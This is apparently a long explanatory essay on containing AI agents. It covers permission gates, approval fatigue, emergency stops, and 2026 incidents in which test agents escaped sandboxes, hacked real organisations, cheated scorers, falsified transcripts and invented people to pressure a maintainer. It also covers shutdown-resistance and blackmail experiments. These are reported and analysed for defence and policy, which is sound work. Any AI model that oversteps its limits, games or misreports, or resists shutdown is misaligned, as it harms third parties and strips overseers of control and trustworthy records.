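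The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from checking a single finished action, such as a draft payment with an amount and a payee. McCann recognises that filters avoid the theorem by examining outputs one at a time. He thinks they fail because nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough, which is a reasonable objection but doesn't come from Rice's theorem. The theorem supports a much weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's subtitle, that behavioural governance of AI "fails structurally".

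McCann also makes a more practical argument about monitoring. If a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways a system can act, each action has a 1 per cent chance of escaping it, and the chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This assumes that the actions are independent. A real agent tends to repeat the same few, so an uncovered route might never come up or might come up in every task. An unmonitored action may also be harmless. But he is right that a small gap matters more for an agent that takes thousands of actions than for one that takes ten.

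The theorem doesn't apply to a gate on structured requests, because the gate only checks whether a request has the required permission and doesn't predict what the program will eventually do. This makes the gate reliable, but it also means the gate can approve every step in a harmful sequence of actions.

### Permitted steps and forbidden results

One advantage of a gate is that it doesn't require a judgement about intentions. If the gate compares a server's address with a list, the result is the same however persuasive a letter of authorisation the user pastes in.

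But suppose the retailer also lets its invoice agent update suppliers' records. A thief sends a forged invoice with new bank details for a known supplier. The agent updates the record, then drafts a payment to that supplier for an expected amount. It had permission for both steps, but together they direct the money to the thief.

McCann's design has the same weakness. If the rules allow an agent to query the database and to use the browser, the gate may approve both, and the data still gets out. McCann reports a proof that combining two governed parts produces a governed whole. However, "governed" here means that every action went through the gate, which doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. He acknowledges that a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully.

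The retailer can write rules for combinations, such as having one agent update the records and another draft payments, so that neither does both. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend separating agents by function like this and strictly controlling what they pass to each other. Another rule could require someone to telephone a supplier whose bank account has recently changed. Computer scientists have also developed systems that track where data goes, which could stop customer records from leaving by any route, whichever tools handled them.

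Someone still has to think of the combination first. McCann estimates that the number of possibilities grows as M^(N×K) for an agent with N tools, M possible settings for each and K steps. With only three tools, ten settings and five steps, that is 10¹⁵, far too many to review. It is more practical to start from the few results that would be harmful, such as money going to a new account, and put a gate just before each one. This works well for payments, which are easy to recognise, but less well for software, where a security flaw may result from several changes that each look harmless.

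A gate may also check which agent is acting without checking who instructed it. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an agent installs security updates and has permission to change files throughout the company's computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, destroying evidence that the employee had no right to touch. The gate should have checked the employee's permissions as well as the agent's, which requires the same kind of reliable identity check as verified-user access.

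A gate avoids judging intentions only because people made most of the judgements when they wrote the rules. They leave the cases they couldn't settle in advance to a human approver.

### Approvers who approve by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans to a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, one reason for the change was that users approved 97 per cent of the requests.

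This figure doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. The blog Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic that gives better evidence. People reviewing an agent's commands stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The share that people stopped fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests.

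Anthropic benefits from this result, because an agent that doesn't have to wait for its user gets more done. People in a test may also be less careful than they would be with their own files. But the reviewers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even at the start, before they had much time to get tired. Organisations should therefore treat this kind of approval as a weak safeguard, even though a person is involved.

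The classifier did far better, but it still missed 116 dangerous commands. It also judges the content of each command, which brings back the uncertainty that a gate was supposed to avoid. A classifier makes sense for routine commands, where the alternative is a bored human reviewer. For an action like releasing a large payment, it should supplement the fixed limits and the human approver.

Organisations can also ask for approval less often. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only about 3 per cent of its individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully. The retailer could put ordinary invoices from established suppliers into one daily list, and ask for a separate decision only when an account is new or an amount is unusual.

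The article in Mondaq likewise warns that too many approvals lead people to approve mechanically. It suggests looking for approval rates that stay close to 100 per cent, very short review times, empty comment fields, and one person handling most of the risky decisions. These signs are useful but ambiguous, since a good agent would also have a high approval rate. The retailer could learn more by occasionally adding a test payment that looks fraudulent to the queue and seeing whether anyone stops it.

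The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a human also approve those with high stakes. Agents don't get tired, but if they all use the same model they may make the same mistake, so their agreement could provide very little assurance.

### A more intelligent agent behind the same gate

The controls described so far are meant for agents about as capable as today's. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, considers what would happen with a much more intelligent agent. Luuk works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, and his paper is a preprint.

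He separates intelligence, knowledge and control, which people often combine under "capability". Intelligence is skill at choosing which ideas to test, given the same information and computing power. Knowledge is what a system can look up with the access it starts with. Control is the set of actions it can carry out, given its tools, permissions and physical access. He scores each from 0 to 1 and writes a system's effect on the world as IKC + KC + C. IKC stands for new discoveries that the system puts to use, KC for known procedures that it carries out, and C for power that needs neither intelligence nor knowledge.

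If all three scores are 1, the total is 3. Setting intelligence to 0 lowers the total to 2, but setting control (C) to 0 lowers it to 0, because every term contains C. This fits the fact that even a brilliant system does nothing if it can't act or communicate. But Luuk chose the formula to have this feature and says it isn't a measured law, so it illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it.

He then asks how much faster a more intelligent agent would make discoveries. Each agent tests one idea at a time. With probability b, it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a random pick succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore b + (1 − b)r, and the advantage of an agent with intelligence b₁ over one with intelligence b₂ is

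M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

If b₁ = 0.9, b₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the stronger agent succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 of its tests and the weaker one on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the stronger agent is about 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, r approaches 0 and the advantage rises towards its maximum of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If every idea is good, r is 1 and intelligence makes no difference.

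The ceiling doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, as Luuk stresses, but it does depend on how weak the weaker agent is. Against an agent with b₂ = 0.0009, which picks almost entirely at random, the ceiling is 1,000. We can't use the formula to put a limit on the advantage until we know where existing systems fall on this scale, and nobody has measured that.

Luuk also ran simulations in which agents had to confirm some ideas before they could test others. In the digital version, each test took one unit of time, and there were nine useless ideas for every potentially useful one. The stronger agent finished in 10.5 units on average and the weaker one in 90.3, so the stronger agent was 8.6 times as fast. Luuk then added gates to ten ideas that many others depended on, which made each of them take 20 times as long to test, as if the agent had to wait for authorisation. The stronger agent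 now took 51.5 units and the weaker one 146, so the stronger agent was 2.8 times as fast.

He concludes that gates slow the most intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true relative to each agent's time without gates, because the stronger agent wasted little time there, but the gates delayed the weaker agent more in absolute terms, by about 56 units compared with 41. The stronger agent also finished sooner with gates than the weaker one did without them.

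In the same simulation, limiting intelligence delayed progress more than limiting control did, which is evidence against the paper's title. Adding gates made the stronger agent about five times slower, whereas replacing it with the weaker agent, without gates, made the work 8.6 times slower. Longer authorisation delays would reverse the result, so the comparison mostly reflects the settings that Luuk chose.

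Luuk accepts that lower intelligence slows progress in all his simulations, but he prefers limits on control for other reasons. A less intelligent system is less useful, and another developer could build the more intelligent one anyway. A system with little intelligence can also do great harm if it has enough knowledge and control. Finally, he argues that if AI improves very quickly, nobody will have time to reduce its intelligence, and that if it improves slowly, limits on control will have time to work too. The slow case shows only that both kinds of limit would work. His argument about systems with low intelligence and high control is stronger because it applies to existing agents, such as an invoice agent with access to a bank account, which could empty the account through an ordinary mistake.

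The simulation also assumes that its gates impose delays that "no amount of intelligence can bypass", in Luuk's words, an assumption that critics of authorised spaces dispute. A more intelligent agent in the simulation chooses better ideas to test, but it can't find a flaw in a gate, deceive the person who operates it or discover a route without one. Luuk counts hacking as a gain in control, and nothing in the simulation lets an agent use its intelligence to gain control. The fall from 8.6 to 2.8 therefore shows how much a gate slows an agent that waits at it, but it doesn't show whether an agent would wait.

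He discusses this objection separately from the simulation. Some people think that every complex system has a flaw that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find. He concedes that if they are right, limits on control are ultimately futile and safety depends on alignment, which means making the AI's own aims safe. But he replies that to bypass the limits quickly, the AI would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to use it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could depends on the particular system, so only evidence about real barriers can settle the matter.

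Luuk is most worried about purely digital systems, where an agent can try things at machine speed and use its new access immediately. He recommends adding steps that a program can't perform, such as turning a physical key or getting approval from two people through separate channels, though he expects companies to resist the delay. The retailer could require a finance manager to touch a hardware key before the bank accepts a payment. This would stop an agent that had copied the manager's password, but not one that had convinced the manager the payment was genuine.

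## When an authorised space does not contain the harm

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each published accounts of agents that acted outside the limits people had intended for them. These accounts bear on two claims behind authorised spaces: that people can put a gate on every channel through which a system could do harm, and that the gates hold.

All the agents were taking tests of hacking skill. Testers usually turn off the classifiers for such tests, because blocking a model's answers would hide what it can do. That leaves only the barriers around the agent and any training it has had against attacking other people's computers. The incidents are therefore a severe test of containment, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

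### A barrier that agents overcame

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents shared one internal service, which supplied software packages. Starting on 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face.

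OpenAI described the damage in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. Agents ran their own code in 41 places in the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

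OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. In a summary posted the next day, Greenblatt attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

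Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce correct answers without doing the work, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for the answers. As far as the investigators know, the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

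Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. The investigators found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. These were all small trials, and the investigators did not see any agent succeed in rewriting the original transcripts. Even small trials are worrying, because people need accurate records to see what an agent is doing.

OpenAI already knew about the channel the agents used and had put a gate there. The gate failed because it was software with its own flaws, and the retailer's payment queue might have flaws too. Agents also sent one another messages through a service meant for fetching software. Even a complete list of channels can therefore miss much of what could travel through them.

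### Doors that people left open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did, so they did not have to get past a barrier to reach it.

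In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 took a real company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not discover any of the three until July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

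The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and kept going. Mythos 5 noted early on that its attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, but later reasoned again that everything was a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging because the research model is the newest, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

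OpenAI had a similar accident in a test with Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional company.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. The testers deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent broke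 out of its sandbox.

AISI's counts imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. Both rates are far higher than Anthropic's 6 in 141,006, but they are hard to compare with it because Anthropic doesn't report how many of its runs had a working connection.

AISI relied mainly on instructions to limit the agents' internet use. According to OpenAI, whose model took part, the instructions listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but didn't specify how agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

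Of these incidents, only the Hugging Face breach is evidence that agents can overcome a barrier. The others are evidence that even expert testers leave barriers incomplete, which may be the more common problem.

### What the missing safeguards would have done

Anthropic and OpenAI both claim the safeguards on their public products would have stopped or flagged the dangerous behaviour. OpenAI later tested several of these safeguards. In some tests, adding its products' standing instructions and surrounding software made models more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A separate model that reviews actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

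OpenAI describes some of these results as preliminary, and it already knew what to look for when it obtained them. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards. OpenAI also says its product classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but the test required hacking, so the classifiers would have prevented the breach by blocking the test itself. They might also have stopped an agent that was legitimately checking the retailer's server.

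Anthropic and AISI disabled classifiers for these tests, but the models still had safety training, which often failed to keep agents away from real targets. The incidents are therefore evidence against both loose containment and relying on training alone.

### Negligence or misalignment

Many security specialists attribute the Hugging Face breach to ordinary carelessness, and OpenAI's own timeline supports this view. In late May, agents gained internet access they should not have had, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, OpenAI found that an intruder had administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next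 day. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) say OpenAI's account leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This description seems right about the missing barrier, but it doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company.

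AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as a failure of alignment. A weak barrier explains how the agents got out, but not why 700 of them joined an attack that was outside their tasks by their own reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks. It traces them partly to training, which sometimes rewarded models for cheating or probing their surroundings, and the models did both more often as training went on.

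Models from other companies show the same tendency. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber tests at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the cheating, because in AISI's July incident agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

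People who hold this view tend to expect worse incidents as agents become more capable and better at hiding their reasoning. This worry is related to Amodei's call to pace development. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a middle position in an essay for their publication, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security specialists that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach and that OpenAI failed to use them. But they don't think securing agents is a solved problem, because current methods will fail against more capable agents unless people keep improving them. They want more research on control, practical tools based on existing research,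 and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do. They think extra effort on control would currently do more good than extra effort on alignment, which has had most of the attention and money.

A simple calculation helps compare these positions. A breach requires an agent to try to get out and succeed. Suppose 1 agent in 100 tries and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. Each agent then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, and the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents escapes is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Training that made attempts a hundred times rarer would lower this to about 2 per cent, as would a barrier that let through only 1 attempt in 10,000.

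These figures are invented, and real agents are not independent. The agents in the Hugging Face attack shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others. Still, the calculation shows that better training and better barriers can each greatly reduce the risk, and that it makes sense to start with whichever is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that control is now the cheaper option, since OpenAI had left out precautions that companies already know how to take. Their optimism about the future is harder to share, because their plan still depends on companies taking basic precautions, and they admit that they used to be too confident that companies would.

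### Whether stronger models weaken containment

A more capable model could weaken containment by trying to get out more often or by succeeding more often when it tries.

On 28 September, AISI published a test in which it placed OpenAI's models in a simulation of the internet, with their cyber classifiers off, and watched for attacks on software outside the scope of the task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks affected no real systems. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

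Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is an improvement, but it protects people only if someone who can refuse receives the request.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra exceeds its limits less often than its predecessor. After the Hugging Face breach, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes outside its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian technology site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2 per cent of the time without product safeguards, and that Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports fewer unauthorised or destructive actions in browsing and office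 work.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehaviour and keep another. OpenAI had good reason to train its next model against a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, while AISI was looking for a different kind of attack. Astra may also have detected that AISI's internet was simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers this possibility the main weakness of its test. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

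The clearest evidence on success rates comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI took five months to build it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, in results published in December, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

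This comparison is informative because the network stayed the same while the models changed. But breaking into a company is a different task from breaking out of a sandbox, even if both involve similar software barriers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

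AISI had also made a mistake in setting up Zero Energy that gave the models a better starting position than intended. People who build barriers will keep making such mistakes. A weak agent may never find them, but a stronger one can search faster and more widely, as Anthropic's research model did when it scanned 9,000 targets. The same small misconfiguration therefore becomes more dangerous as models improve.

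AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Testers could check this by giving successive models the same tasks, time and budget in an unchanged sandbox, and including some impossible tasks. They should count escape attempts separately from successful escapes, and repeat the test with the usual safeguards on.

They should also test each new model against an improved sandbox, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, as OpenAI has started to do. If the improved sandboxes kept holding against models that testers had told to escape, containment would be keeping up with the models. The Zero Energy results suggest that a barrier left unchanged will eventually fail, but they don't show whether one that is repeatedly repaired will too.

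### When the answer is the harm

A perfect sandbox would not prevent the harm in the case of the dangerous microbe, because the person who reads the model's answer can use it outside the sandbox. This would be true even if a laboratory ran the model on one computer in a locked room, with no network connection.

In December 2025, the UK government reported that leading AI systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge, and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not have done. These findings make it harder to argue that a model adds nothing to what a determined person could find in a library. They don't show that a novice could make a biological weapon, which would also take materials, equipment and success at many separate steps.

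The laboratory therefore still needs a limit on what the model can do, what it will do or who can use it. An identity check would not stop an approved biologist with bad intentions. A refusal might stop them, but only until someone bypassed it. A bypass would yield much less if the developer had left the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Other people can still add barriers later in the process. For example, a supplier can refuse to sell materials, and health authorities can prepare for outbreaks. These measures don't depend on which model gave the advice, but they take effect only after the knowledge has spread.

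Agents can also persuade people through permitted channels. In AISI's July incident, the agent's fake identities mattered because it could post on a public website where real people would read its posts. In the September simulation, Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. A gate that checks only whether an agent may post a comment won't catch dishonest comments, because that requires reading them and knowing the facts.

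An agent can also try to persuade the people who guard it, such as the finance manager with the hardware key. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code is a hopeful example, but AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Some systems only talk. If the retailer ran a customer-service agent with no tools, the agent could still pressure a customer into buying a warranty he didn't need. Developers could hardly leave out the ability to persuade, because a model that explains things well can usually argue well too. The retailer would have to rely on a model trained not to deceive people, and perhaps on a filter that checks its messages. Filtering would be difficult, since an honest sales pitch and a dishonest one may use the same words and differ only in whether the claims are true.

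### Copies outside the barriers

Whoever runs a model controls its authorised space, so a criminal who downloads an open-weight model can choose to build no barriers at all.

Containment can work well for open-weight models when the operator wants it. The retailer could run one as its invoice agent, behind the same firewall and payment queue, and keep its suppliers' bank details in-house. But its barriers do not restrict another copy that a stranger uses to attack the retailer.

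Refusals and identity checks can at least slow malicious users when a model runs on its developer's own servers, so Narayanan and Kapoor are too pessimistic about such models when they argue that neither alignment nor control helps against these users. Their claim is much closer to the truth for open-weight models. Someone with a copy can remove the classifiers and train away the refusals, so leaving an ability out of the model is the only limit likely to last. O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge filtered out of fairly small models is hard to restore, which is a good reason to filter dangerous biology out of a model before publishing it.

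Hacking skill is probably much harder to leave out. If open models still trail closed ones by the four to eight months that AISI estimated at the end of 2025, an open model that matches GPT-6 Astra could appear in the first half of 2027. An attack on a network like Zero Energy might then cost a few hundred dollars in computing, with no company monitoring how the model is used.

A closed model raises the same problem if someone steals it. After the July breach, OpenAI moved the parameters of the research model and closely related models to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This is a sensible precaution because a stolen copy would not be subject to OpenAI's barriers. The retailer would then have to find and fix the flaw in its server before the thief found it.

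## Emergency stops

When a barrier fails, people need a way to stop the agent before it does more damage. This is popularly called a kill switch, like the button that cuts power to a factory machine. The name is misleading for AI because a model may run on thousands of processors in several buildings and act through other people's computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes companies instead building layers of tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agent and cut off the resources it needs.

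### What a stop has to do

Suppose the online retailer's finance manager notices the invoice agent drafting payments to accounts nobody recognises. She first needs to stop the model running so that it produces no more output. If the retailer rents the model from a developer, she can stop only her company's sessions, while the developer can stop everyone's.

She also has to cut off access. If a scheduling program starts the agent every morning, the agent will start again tomorrow unless someone disables that program. The developer may also need to block particular users, for example if a criminal is directing the agent through a stolen account.

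After a model stops, a program the agent wrote may still be running and can keep using the agent's credentials. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a tool called Agent Kill Switch that deals with this. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and the tool then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. MuleSoft claims that the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it.

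Finally, the manager has to cancel any instructions the agent has already sent to other systems. Say she approved an $8,000 payment at four o'clock and learns at five that the account belongs to a thief. Stopping the agent won't stop the payment, because the order is already a valid instruction from the retailer. The retailer holds approved payments overnight, so she can still cancel this one herself. By the next morning she would have to ask the bank to recall it, and if the thief has withdrawn the money, she may never get it back.

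Other actions can also continue to have effects after an agent is stopped. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test, ending the test would not have taken the package offline or removed it from the computers that had already run it. A complete stop therefore requires a list of the places where an agent's actions can still have effects, and contact details for people who can intervene there.

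Some problems can be handled without a full shutdown. Throttling slows a system, for example by cutting the invoice agent's limit from 200 drafts a day to 20, which gives people time to check each one. Suspension halts the work but keeps its state, so the agent can resume where it left off. Shutdown ends the processes, and someone has to restart the system from scratch. Deleting the model is a separate step and usually a bad idea in an emergency, because investigators will want to examine it.

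### Finding what to stop

People can stop an AI system only if they can find and reach it. The invoice agent is easy to stop because the retailer chose the machine it runs on, issued its only key and approved its two connections. The manager can use the list of what the agent is authorised to use to see what to switch off. If staff had let the agent install its own tools and open its own accounts, she would have to find out what it had installed and opened before she could stop it.

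OpenAI had this problem in July, when it took a week to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A perfect off switch would have made no difference during that week unless someone had pressed it for another reason. Anthropic took months to discover the first break-in by its own models.

OpenAI also could not shut everything down itself. It could stop the models, because they ran on its own processors, but only Hugging Face could shut down the code that the agents had left running inside Hugging Face's systems. Similarly, if an agent copied its own parameters to a stranger's server, only the server's owner, not the developer, could shut down that copy of the model.

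For this reason an emergency stop can't replace an authorised space. The more freedom an agent has, the longer it takes to find everything it has started, which weakens some people's hope that an agent can be given more freedom as long as someone is ready to intervene.

### When to stop

An operator can stop a system at the first sign of trouble or wait for clear evidence of harm. Waiting avoids needless interruptions, but the system can do a lot of damage, some of it permanent, while people gather evidence.

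One way to choose is to compare expected costs. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* is the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* is the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C/H*. Pausing the invoice agent for an hour might cost the retailer $200 in staff time, while a day of fraudulent payments could cost $50,000. The manager should then pause the agent whenever the chance of fraud is above 200/50,000, or 0.4 per cent, and expect nearly all her stops to be unnecessary.

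The calculation is different for a developer deciding whether to shut down a model for everyone. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. It catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless sessions, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only 8 of the 1,008 alarms, or 0.8 per cent, are real. If a shutdown costs $20 million and would prevent a $1 billion disaster, it is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is above 2 per cent, so a single alarm isn't enough. If human reviewers then dismiss 90 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 8 of the remaining 108, or 7.4 per cent, are real. That would justify a shutdown if every real alarm meant a disaster of that size.

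These numbers are invented, but they support a graded response. A monitor can pause one session automatically on weak evidence, because a mistaken pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. Halting a whole model requires stronger evidence, but still much less than certainty. People who see a thousand false alarms a day may stop taking alarms seriously, and the formula doesn't account for this drawback of early triggers.

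An automatic stop also works only if the monitor detects the problem, and present monitors often don't. Axios reports that Anthropic showed its monitoring system 40 specially designed simulated attacks, ten times each. The system caught only 8 of them every time and never caught 20, so an automatic stop that depended on it would have missed at least half of the attacks. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The simulated attacks may have been harder to spot than typical misbehaviour, and the results come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

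After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed its procedure to require staff to pause any activity that triggers an alarm from its monitor, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. OpenAI says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

This is an improvement, because an alert now leads to a pause if nobody can resolve it. The change doesn't help if staff misjudge the alarm, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let the same test continue after the alert in June. Thirty minutes is also a long time for hundreds of agents that share what they discover. That is a good argument for making the first pause automatic and letting people decide afterwards whether to lift it.

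### Models that interfere with shutdown

A stop may also fail because the model resists it. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported the best-known experiments on this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). It gave models simple maths problems on a test computer. Partway through, the models received a notice that the computer would soon shut down, which would leave some problems unsolved. The researchers counted how often a model interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

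In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not mention allowing it, and in 7 of 100 when they told it to allow the shutdown. In some later versions, the highest rate of interference was 97 per cent.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, since Palisade had told them to finish the problems and also to accept the shutdown. When the two researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found much less interference, though some models still interfered occasionally. The interference therefore seems to come more from models' persistence in finishing tasks than from anything like a wish to survive. This is only partly reassuring,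 because an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested a related situation in which models worked as email agents at a fictional company and learned that the company was about to replace them and that the manager responsible was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. In another version, Opus 4 tried blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of the runs in which it stated that it was being tested. The Indian Express (2026) cites this research as one reason experts doubt that kill switches would work.

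These experiments, which used models from 2025, show what a model may do in an artificial situation, not how often it happens in ordinary use. Palisade's models could interfere with shutdown because the mechanism was on a computer they controlled. The retailer's agent has no such control over the cloud company that runs its model, so the company can end the session without the agent's cooperation. Engineers should therefore keep the stop, and the credentials for using it, outside the agent's authorised space.

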